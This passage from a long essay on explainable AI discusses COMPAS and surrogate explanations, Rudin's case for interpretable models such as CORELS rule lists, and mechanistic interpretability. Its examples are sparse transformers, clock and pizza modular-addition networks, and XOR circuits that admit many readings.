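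Their conclusion is also uncertain, and they admit that only the designers of COMPAS could verify it. They had no answers to the questions about work, education or drug use, which also affect the scores. Adding race slightly improved the predictions in all eight comparisons, perhaps because it stood in for the missing answers. Race is not one of the 137 variables, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI. But a question about low-paid work could raise black defendants' scores more often than white defendants'.

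It is therefore unproven that ProPublica misdescribed COMPAS. But models with and without race approximated the scores almost equally well, so a close match cannot settle whether the scores depend on race. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a developer can build a surrogate explanation that hides a model's reliance on race.

### Rudin's argument against surrogates

Rudin draws a broader conclusion about decisions that seriously affect people's lives. Her argument has four steps.

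1. If a surrogate gives the same output as the original model for every input, nobody needs the original, because the surrogate could do its job.
2. If it does not, it is wrong about some inputs.
3. People who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust the explanations, and so cannot trust the original model because of them.
4. Organisations should therefore use an interpretable model from the start wherever one performs as well.

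Suppose a surrogate agrees with a risk model on 90% of 10,000 defendants and gives the opposite rating for the other 1,000. If the model rates exactly 1,000 people high risk, a surrogate that rates everyone low risk achieves this 90% agreement, but it is wrong about every person who might want to know the reason for a high score.

Step 3 overstates the problem in one respect. Anyone who has both models can run them on each defendant, find the 1,000 cases where they disagree and withhold those explanations. The other 9,000 explanations match the verdict, but some may give the wrong reason for it, as the income rule did for the loan applicant. Rudin considers wrong reasons a more important problem than imperfect agreement.

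It also complicates step 1. A surrogate that matched the original on every input could replace it in future decisions but misrepresent how the original produced a past one. Someone already in prison because of a score may care more about the past decision.

Fleisher replies to step 3 with a comparison to scientific idealisations, but the comparison helps an engineer looking for faults more than a judge considering one defendant. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" so that nobody mistakes them for accounts of what the model did.

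She also has practical objections to COMPAS. The score ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves, but many may not know this because they cannot see the formula. Long questionnaires also make typing mistakes more likely. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three entries it is about 3%. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the mistake on his form only afterwards, and could not show that it had affected his score.

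### Three rules in place of COMPAS

As an alternative, Rudin offers a short list of rules that a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned from the Broward County data.

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
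- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) tested lists of this kind on the records of 6,907 people. They split the records into ten parts and, for each part, learned a list from the other nine and tested it on that one. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%. Accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points from one part to another, so the difference is too small to show that either was more accurate. About 46% of the people were arrested again, so predicting "no arrest" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time.

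Angelino and colleagues also tried eight other algorithms, including random forests, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. Matching COMPAS alone would not show that three rules can compete with machine learning, because COMPAS is a handmade formula. An even shorter list, which used only age and prior offences, did about as well.

CORELS searches for the list *d* that minimises

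(share of training cases that *d* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *d*).

LIME's formula has the same form, but LIME measures error against the opaque model's outputs, while CORELS measures it against what the defendants went on to do. λ is the penalty for each extra rule. Angelino and colleagues used λ = 0.005 and about 6,217 training cases, so an extra rule had to correct at least 32 predictions to be worth adding.

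Checking every list would take far too long, so CORELS eliminates many lists at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 34% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.34 + 0.015 = 0.355. Another list begins with two rules that alone misclassify 35% of all defendants. Later rules apply only to people the first two did not cover, so they cannot undo those errors, and the total is at least 0.35 + 0.010 = 0.36. CORELS can therefore skip every list that begins with those two rules. On the Broward County data, it took about a minute to find the best list and prove that no other list built from the same conditions had a lower total on the training cases.

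The finished list is easy to criticise. It predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record, but not for a 24-year-old man with three prior offences. The 20-year-old gets an exact explanation of his result, but he may well think his age and sex are bad reasons to keep him in jail.

Replacing COMPAS also does not remove the racial gap in errors. When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race, none of the best lists used it. Yet lists without race still wrongly predicted an arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones, as COMPAS did. The researchers suggest that this is because the black defendants were younger and had more crimes on their records (4.4 on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants). A gap like the one ProPublica found can therefore arise even when a model does not use race as an input. Angelino and colleagues claim that people can debate a model's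 fairness more easily when they can see the model, but they do not claim that their own lists are fair.

### What makes one model simpler than another

CORELS measures simplicity by the number of rules, but other measures may rank the same models differently. Suppose a test uses five yes-or-no risk factors and predicts an arrest if at least three are present. As a points system, it is very short, with one point for each factor and a threshold of three. A decision tree that checks one factor at a time has to check up to five factors and has 20 endpoints. But if the test predicts an arrest when exactly one of two factors is present, a tree needs only four endpoints, and no points system with a single threshold can represent this rule.

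Even trees and rule lists are hard to compare. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) reports that rule lists can express more than trees of the same size, but it measures a tree's size by its depth and a list's size by the number of conditions in its longest rule. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) instead counts a model's features, the interactions between them, and the features whose effects change direction. A model that scores low on all three is easier to summarise, but according to the paper, people may still be unable to interpret it directly.

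Counting weights also works for neural networks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) points out that a very simple one-layer network is equivalent to linear regression, so it makes little sense to call every regression simple and every network complex. The paper also describes complexity as an often misleading guide to interpretability.

None of these counts depends on who is reading the model. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) treats interpretability as how well a given person can understand a model's decisions on a given task by looking only at the model. A nurse who adds up risk points every day may find a points system easier to understand than a tree, while a lawyer may prefer the tree. Rudin also thinks there can be no single definition of interpretability. People can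 keep only about seven things in mind at once, which favours short models for tabular data, but a short list of pixels would not help with a photograph.

### A limit on short descriptions

Description length is a more general measure, because it applies to any model that a computer can run. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses it to prove a version of Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong. Let *f* be the function that the opaque model computes and *g* a proposed explanation. If

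*K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*,

where *c* is a constant that depends only on the kind of computer used to define *K*, then *f* and *g* give different outputs for at least one input.

If *f* and *g* agreed on every input, they would be the same function. The shortest program for *g* would then also compute *f*, so *K*(*f*) could not be greater than *K*(*g*). This contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler.

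One wrong output may not matter much, especially if the input never occurs in practice. Rao also claims that, for a random yes-or-no function, almost any explanation shorter than the function's full table of answers will be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation three quarters as long as the table could store three quarters of the answers and, for the remaining inputs, always give whichever answer is more common among them. It would be wrong for at most about an eighth of all inputs. Rao's reasoning does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, and an explanation that people could read would usually be far shorter.

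A more serious limitation is that *K*(*f*) depends only on the function, not on the size of the network that computes it. Suppose someone trains a network with ten million weights to report whether a whole number is even. One line of code would describe the network's behaviour perfectly. Rao accepts that simple functions have simple, exact explanations, and researchers have found a real example in a network that does clock arithmetic.

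No program can calculate *K* for every function. A researcher can show that *K* is small by finding a short program, but a failed search does not show that *K* is large. The theorem therefore cannot establish that a particular opaque model has no short and exact explanation. COMPAS probably has one in Northpointe's secret formula. The theorem is also not an objection to using the CORELS list, which is meant to predict arrests and does not have to reproduce COMPAS.

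### Whether replacement costs accuracy

The case for replacement depends on step 4 of Rudin's argument, which requires an interpretable model that performs as well as the opaque one. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) accept that such models exist for some applications but argue that using only interpretable models is often a severe limitation.

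Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained more accuracy by interpreting the results, which exposed problems in the data that they could correct. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted as well as black boxes on the contest's data.

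*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The remaining 10% could matter. The best models of the Broward County data reached about 66% accuracy, compared with 54% for always predicting the more common outcome. If predictive power means that improvement, losing a tenth of it would mean about 120 more wrong predictions per 10,000 people. All these results date from 2020 or earlier, so they do not settle how simple models compare with the newest methods for tabular data.

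Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. A Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is close enough to the best. When data are limited, many different models may be almost equally good, and a larger and more varied set is more likely to contain a simple one. The similar results from many algorithms in Broward County fit this idea, but Rudin presents it as a conjecture, and a large set could still lack a model that people can understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists describing Rashomon sets among ten technical challenges for the field.

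Equally accurate models in these sets could disagree about many people. If two models were each right about 6,600 people out of 10,000 but made entirely different mistakes, they would disagree about 6,800. In Rudin's view, this variety gives experts more freedom to choose a model they can interpret. But if an equally accurate model would have called a defendant low risk, she can fairly ask why the court used the one that called her high risk, and reading that model's rules will not tell her.

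Opaque models are harder to replace for photographs, because deep networks are much more accurate on them than simpler methods. Rudin describes a compromise, a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It chooses a species by adding up the weighted similarities. It was about as accurate as the opaque networks from which her collaborators built it. The addition is easy to follow, but a deep network still calculates the similarities, so a person can see that it treats two heads as similar but not why.

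Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She suggested that governments could forbid black boxes for certain decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem.

### A language model with most of its weights set to zero

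Nobody has found a short list of rules that can write computer programs, so a language model has no obvious CORELS-style replacement. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Python code. At each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

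They then gave the models 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations of a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it with every other component frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well overall.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in three steps.

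1. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second signal to the place where the closing mark belongs.
3. The copied signal determines which mark the model predicts.

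Freezing everything outside the circuits preserved the models' performance on the tasks, and removing only the circuits severely damaged it. Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model decides how many square brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

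Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Making a model of a given size sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger sparse models improved on both measures, but it remains difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

The explanations also cover very little of what the models do. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation accounts for the nine that this task uses.

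*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be interpreted individually, unlike weights in dense models. This is progress, but sparse transformers are not yet easy to understand, even though they have relatively few non-zero weights. A person who could explain each of a million weights would still struggle to follow them all together.

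Gao and colleagues also hope to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two models' internal signals at every layer. The sparse model then serves as a surrogate that has to match the dense model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. This should make it harder for the surrogate to reach the right output through different steps, although the results so far are preliminary.

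## A network that does clock arithmetic, explained by its mechanism

A meeting that starts at 7 and lasts 8 hours ends at 3. To work this out, you add the two numbers and, if the total is more than 12, subtract 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and it works the same way with any other whole number in place of 12. A small neural network can learn to give the right answer for every pair of numbers. The rule then describes the network's input-output behaviour with a fidelity of 1, and few descriptions could be simpler. But researchers who examined the inner workings of such networks found that they compute the answer in a different way.

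Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add modulo 113. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the highest-scoring one. It has one layer, with four attention heads, 512 hidden units and well over 200,000 weights. It receives the numbers as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input shows that 57 comes after 56.

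Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

### Addition by rotation

The trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle. It adds them in three steps.

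1. The first weights turn each number *a* into the coordinates of a point, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and *k* is a frequency, the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes round the circle.
2. The attention heads and hidden units combine the coordinates of the two points, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
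3. The last weights give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

On a 12-hour clock, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The coordinates of 7 are (−0.87, −0.5) and those of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87). The angle-addition identities give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. Adding the angles directly gives 210 + 240 = 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees. The calculation needs no separate step to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the start.

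One circle would not separate the answers very well, so the network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the wrong answer about 1.4.

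### Evidence from taking the network apart

Nanda and colleagues first used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves, and found that only six frequencies had a noticeable presence in the first weights. Later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. The last weights use ten signals from the hidden units, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the trigonometric identities accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation in each signal.

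These patterns could have been by-products of some other process, so the researchers also removed or replaced components of the network, which is called ablation. They measured the effect by the loss, which is lower when the network assigns higher probability to correct answers.

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably.
- Removing every other frequency lowered it by 70%.
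- Replacing the 433 hidden units with their formulas raised it by 3% and had no effect on accuracy.
- Removing the ten signals raised it to 5.27. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

The 70% and the 3% are less informative than they sound, because the loss was only about 0.00000024 to begin with. The contrast between the last result and the others is much better evidence. The network did worse than random guessing without the ten signals, but slightly better than before when they were all it kept from the hidden units.

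The explanation still simplifies the network slightly. At frequency 14, for example, the network multiplies the product of the cosines by 44.6 and the product of the sines by 43.6, but the identity requires these numbers to be equal. The other 79 hidden units do not fit the single-frequency formula as well. Nanda and colleagues idealise too, but they checked how much their idealisations matter by putting them into the network and running it.

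### The same sums by another method

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention, which can multiply signals together, and it used the method described above, which they call the clock. In the second, they fixed the attention to always give both numbers equal weight. This network also placed the numbers on circles and learned to answer correctly, but it used a different method, which they call the pizza.

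The pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers and doubles its angle. For 7 and 8, the midpoint lies at 225 degrees. Doubling this gives 450 degrees, equivalent to 90, which is again 3 o'clock. For 1 and 8, which are more than half a circle apart, the midpoint lies at 315 degrees rather than at 135, the average of the two angles, but doubling either angle leads to 270 degrees, or 9 o'clock. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, which gives the method its name. The network can find the right slices using absolute values, which hidden units can easily compute, without multiplying its inputs.

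| Hours | Sum of the angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance of the midpoint from the centre | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 90° | 225° | 0.97 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 150° | 75° | 0.71 | 5 |
| 1 and 8 | 270° | 315° | 0.26 | 9 |
| 1 and 7 | 240° | none | 0 | 8 |
| 2 and 8 | 300° | none | 0 | 10 |

The pizza method fails for 1 and 7 because they are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. 2 and 8 have the same midpoint but a different answer, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two sums. The clock method scores an answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The pizza method multiplies that by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero for opposite numbers. Nobody could predict this failure from the rule "add and take the remainder", which treats 1 + 7 like any other sum.

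No two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle of 59, but some nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacing. On one circle, 5 and 15 are 183 degrees apart, so their midpoint is almost at the centre. On another, they are only 43 degrees apart, and the midpoint is easy to place.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles. With only one circle left, the pizza network answered 32.8% of the sums correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, as the mechanism predicts. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly. The clock network still answered every sum correctly with three circles, and with one circle its accuracy did not depend on the difference. Before any circles were removed, the pizza network also answered every sum correctly, and the weakness showed only as lower scores for some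 correct answers.

The two methods are easy to confuse. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles of the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, but the clock formula still accounted for about 75%. Someone who knew only the clock method might have accepted it as the explanation. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the clock formula accounted for 95%. This is good evidence that the network did use the clock method, because the clock formula can account for at most about 81% of the variation in a pure pizza network's scores.

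Small design choices can determine which method a network learns. As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored ordinary attention, networks switched from the pizza method to the clock method, and wider networks switched later. Some networks may combine the two. Many others use neither. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. The rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of those networks unexplained.

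*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for one abstract algorithm behind these different circuits. If one exists, whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how detailed the description is. A single network may also fit several rival descriptions of its mechanism equally well.

### What makes this a mechanistic explanation

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published a well-known account of mechanisms in philosophy of science in 2000. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies their account to neural networks. On this account, a mechanism has organised entities and activities, and conditions under which it starts and stops. In the clock network, the entities include the attention heads, hidden units and weights. Their activities are placing numbers on circles, multiplying coordinates and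 adding scores. The process starts when the network receives two numbers and an equals sign, and ends when one answer has the highest score.

To discover a mechanism, scientists divide a task into smaller operations (decomposition) and find which parts perform them (localisation). Sometimes they also build a working model from what they have learned (recomposition). Nanda and colleagues decomposed addition into the three steps and located the second in the attention heads and hidden units.

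A list of parts and activities could still include some that make no difference. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation helps to exclude these. On his account, *x* causes *y* if intervening on *x* changes *y*. Ablating frequency 35 changes the scores, so that frequency is one of their causes. The sixth frequency in the first weights is also part of the network, but later parts hardly use it.

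Some philosophers would object that a neural network is a piece of mathematics, and that a complete mechanistic explanation has to include the physical parts that carry out the computation. Rabiza accepts that explanations of networks are incomplete in this sense and calls them "mechanism sketches", a term from earlier work by Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver. This seems reasonable for the clock network, because its performance on opposite numbers would be the same on any computer that ran it correctly.

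Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set stricter conditions. They say that a mechanistic explanation must concern the model itself, refer to real entities in it, follow the causal process from beginning to end without gaps, and be falsifiable. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, another name for fidelity, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's.

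The arithmetic rule gives the same answers as the network but does not describe how the network computes them, so it has behavioural but not explanatory faithfulness. To add 7 and 8, the rule first produces 15 and then reduces it to 3. The clock method has no such intermediate step, because 15 and 3 are the same point on the circle.

### Why it might be worth looking inside

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that most explainable AI research follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, choosing a method such as LIME or counterfactual explanation for each context. They accept that this often works but do not think the combined results explain how a model works as a whole. They want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by combining many methods and testing rival hypotheses over time. They expect this to improve prediction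 and control.

Kästner and Crook's main example of prediction is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with the text that appeared alongside them on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that no one could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability testing. Highlighting the label, as LIME might, would not explain why CLIP relied on it either. Researchers traced this reliance to units inside the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport used a similar model to look for weapons.

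A tester who thought of putting labels on objects would have discovered the problem without knowing anything about these units. But there are far too many possible images to test them all, and knowing the mechanism can suggest which ones to try. Modular addition is unusual because it has only 12,769 sums, so anyone can check them all and find out whether the finished network is reliable without looking inside it. It is a good task for testing methods of explanation, but it cannot show how much those methods would add to the safety of a model with too many inputs to check.

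According to the argument from control, someone who knows which part does what can change that part and leave the rest alone. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) applies this idea to network design. Since networks often add by rotation, it proposes constraining them so that they have less freedom to do anything else, and predicts that they will then skip the long period of memorisation. Ablation already gives researchers a crude form of control, since they can disable addition by removing ten signals. Making a useful change to one ability is much harder in a network with thousands of them.

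Looking inside a network can also reveal processes that tests of behaviour miss. Nanda and colleagues measured how much their network depended on the five frequencies at earlier points in its training, and found that training had three phases.

- Up to about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the frequencies.
- From then until about 9,400, it gradually built up the rotation mechanism. Its performance barely changed, either on the training pairs or on the others.
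- Between about 9,400 and 14,000, it lost what it had memorised, and its performance on the other pairs suddenly improved.

For about 8,000 passes, then, the way the network produced its answers to the training pairs was changing, but this was not visible in its test results. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to show that interpretability can help explain how networks learn, as well as how they work once trained.

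Here the tests missed an improvement. Advocates of mechanistic interpretability are more concerned that tests will miss something harmful, which the same approach might also detect. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had already analysed the finished network. They also say that their measures could not have predicted when the sudden improvement would come. A developer who wanted an early warning would have to recognise an unfamiliar mechanism before it had any visible effect.

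The work also takes a lot of time and expertise, and companies may release new models faster than anyone can analyse them. Kästner and Crook reply that what researchers learn about one model may carry over to others. They cite a principle that systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should come to work in similar ways. The clock and pizza networks are a reason not to rely on this principle, since fairly small changes in design led to different methods. They don't refute it, though, because modular addition is a simple task and may leave more room for alternatives than a complex one does. In any case, Kästner and Crook think the effort of mechanistic explanation might be justified only where a lot is at stake.

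### Why the answer was 3

Suppose someone gives a network 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock and asks why it answered 3. "Because 7 and 8 make 15, which is 3 hours past 12" seems a better explanation than one about cosines. She can follow it without any training, apply it to other sums, and see why the answer was not 4. It also passes a version of Woodward's test. If she changes the 8 to a 9, the answer changes to 4, as the rule implies. The rule correctly describes the effects of changing the inputs and leaves out only the effects of changes inside the network.

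The rule also applies to more networks than the mechanism does. If a clock network, a pizza network and an unanalysed network all answer 3, their common feature is that they add correctly modulo 12. Explaining the answer as the sum of two angles would be wrong for the pizza network and perhaps for the unanalysed one, so the rule better explains why all three agree.

A defender of mechanisms could reply that the rule explains why 3 is the correct answer, which is an epistemic justification, but not why the network gave it. After 1,400 training passes, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied answered about 3,830 training pairs correctly because it had memorised them. The rule would have matched its behaviour perfectly on those pairs, but someone who took the rule for an explanation would have wrongly expected the network to do equally well on the other 8,939. The rule also cannot explain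 a network's mistakes. If a pizza network with a single circle gets 1 + 7 wrong, for example, the rule implies a different answer from the one the network gave.

So the rule is the better explanation for a user of a finished network that someone has checked on every input, but a poor one for a developer still trying to find out whether the network has learned to add. Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations for various non-specialist audiences from explanations for theorists, and place mechanistic interpretability with the latter.

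Even defenders of mechanistic explanation accept some of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on what the person already understands and wants to do with it. They still think that whether an explanation matches the steps inside the model doesn't depend on who is asking. Rabiza suggests that descriptions of one mechanism at different levels of detail could serve different people, with a simplified overview for users and the hidden units for developers. That would not quite satisfy the person who asked about 7 + 8, because even the simplest overview of the clock mechanism is that the network adds angles, which may not interest her. The arithmetic rule belongs to what the cognitive scientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what a system computes and why, while the choice between clock and pizza belongs to his algorithmic level.

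The arithmetic explanation was available from the start because people already knew how to add modulo 113. Most tasks that call for an opaque model, such as telling cats from dogs, have no known rule. For those tasks, a person who wants an explanation without the mechanism may have to accept a surrogate model that does not always match the network's output.

### How far the method extends

Nanda and colleagues describe their analysis, which took a lot of manual work on a small network whose only task has a known solution, as a proof of concept. They expect larger models to use more and bigger circuits, and think that researchers would need to automate much of the analysis.

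Researchers have explained parts of larger networks. The fullest example that Kästner and Crook discuss is a circuit that detects curves in Google's InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others traced it through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Early units detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into curves of a particular orientation. To rule out that the units were responding to certain curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial images and found that colour and whether the shapes were filled in made no difference. They then set the weights of a new circuit by hand according to their explanation, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original.

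This is a demanding test, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce a working circuit. But detecting curves is only one early step in recognising an object, so the success does not show that people could explain the later steps in a few sentences too.

In language models, single units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Rabiza describes how Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in 2023 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's activity using a larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 512 units in a small transformer, they obtained more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and units without knowing which were which found the features much easier to interpret, and activating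 a feature had predictable effects on the output.

A catalogue of features identifies possible parts of a mechanism without fully explaining how they work together, so it falls well short of the step-by-step account that Nanda and colleagues gave of modular addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method also relies on assumptions, such as that only a few features are active at once. If a model represented something in another way, the autoencoder might miss it or split it misleadingly.

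A model's size does not necessarily prevent researchers from explaining its mechanism. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, too many for anyone to examine one by one. Kästner and Crook respond that researchers look for patterns, which can involve many parameters and recur throughout a network, and that a useful explanation does not have to describe every parameter. A deeper worry is that a model could rely on concepts that no person can grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts". They think interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant, but they offer this as a conjecture, without arguing for it.

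*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, after it had learned to do modular addition with pictures instead of numbers. This suggests that the mechanism is not unique to transformers, but the task is no harder than before. Rabiza (2026) still presents the curve circuit and the language-model features as proofs of principle, and claims only that such methods can open the black box "at least partially".

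Even a complete explanation of a large model might not explain what a product built on it does. For example, a language model may pass 7 + 8 to a calculator program and copy out the result. Its weights would help explain why it used the calculator, but explaining how the system added the numbers would require examining the calculator.

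## A tiny logic network with many equally good mechanisms

Zhong and colleagues could tell a clock network from a pizza network because the right formula fitted each network better than the wrong one. This comparison cannot rule out a third mechanism that fits just as well. Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task as if there could be only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough for them to check a large share of the possible explanations.

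They trained the networks to compute logic functions such as XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it for mechanisms with the two methods that researchers use on larger models.

- In a "where-then-what" search, researchers look for a circuit that still gives the right answers when they remove the rest of the network. They then work out what each unit in the circuit computes.
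- In a "what-then-where" search, they start with an algorithm that could solve the task and look for units whose activity matches its steps.

The where-then-what search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and accepted an interpretation if every unit's gate fitted the gates that fed into it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 acceptable interpretations, for a total of 45,543. In the what-then-where search, they tried only two algorithms. Both fitted, and their steps could be matched to units in 159 ways.

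### One network, several readings

XOR can take more than one logical form. Two of them are:

- (A or B) and not (A and B), which means "at least one, but not both"
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B)), which means "not both, and not neither"

Several interpretations can fit the same network, as in this invented example with two hidden units. Unit P adds the inputs A and B. Unit Q adds the same inputs, subtracts 0.5, and replaces a negative result with 0. The output unit computes 3P − 4Q and returns 1 if the result is above 0.5.

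| A | B | P | Q | 3P − 4Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we count P as "on" above 0.5 and Q as "on" above 1. Then P stands for "at least one input is 1", Q stands for "both inputs are 1", and the answer is 1 when P is on and Q is off. But we could also count P as on above 1.5 and Q as on above 0.25. Then P stands for "both inputs are 1", Q stands for "at least one input is 1", and the answer is 1 when Q is on and P is off. Both readings give the right answer for all four input pairs. I will call the first OR-in-P and the second OR-in-Q.

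In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained, one unit similarly counted as "not both" with a cut-off of −0.003 and as "neither" with a cut-off of 0.321. Either reading fitted as long as the neighbouring unit took the other role.

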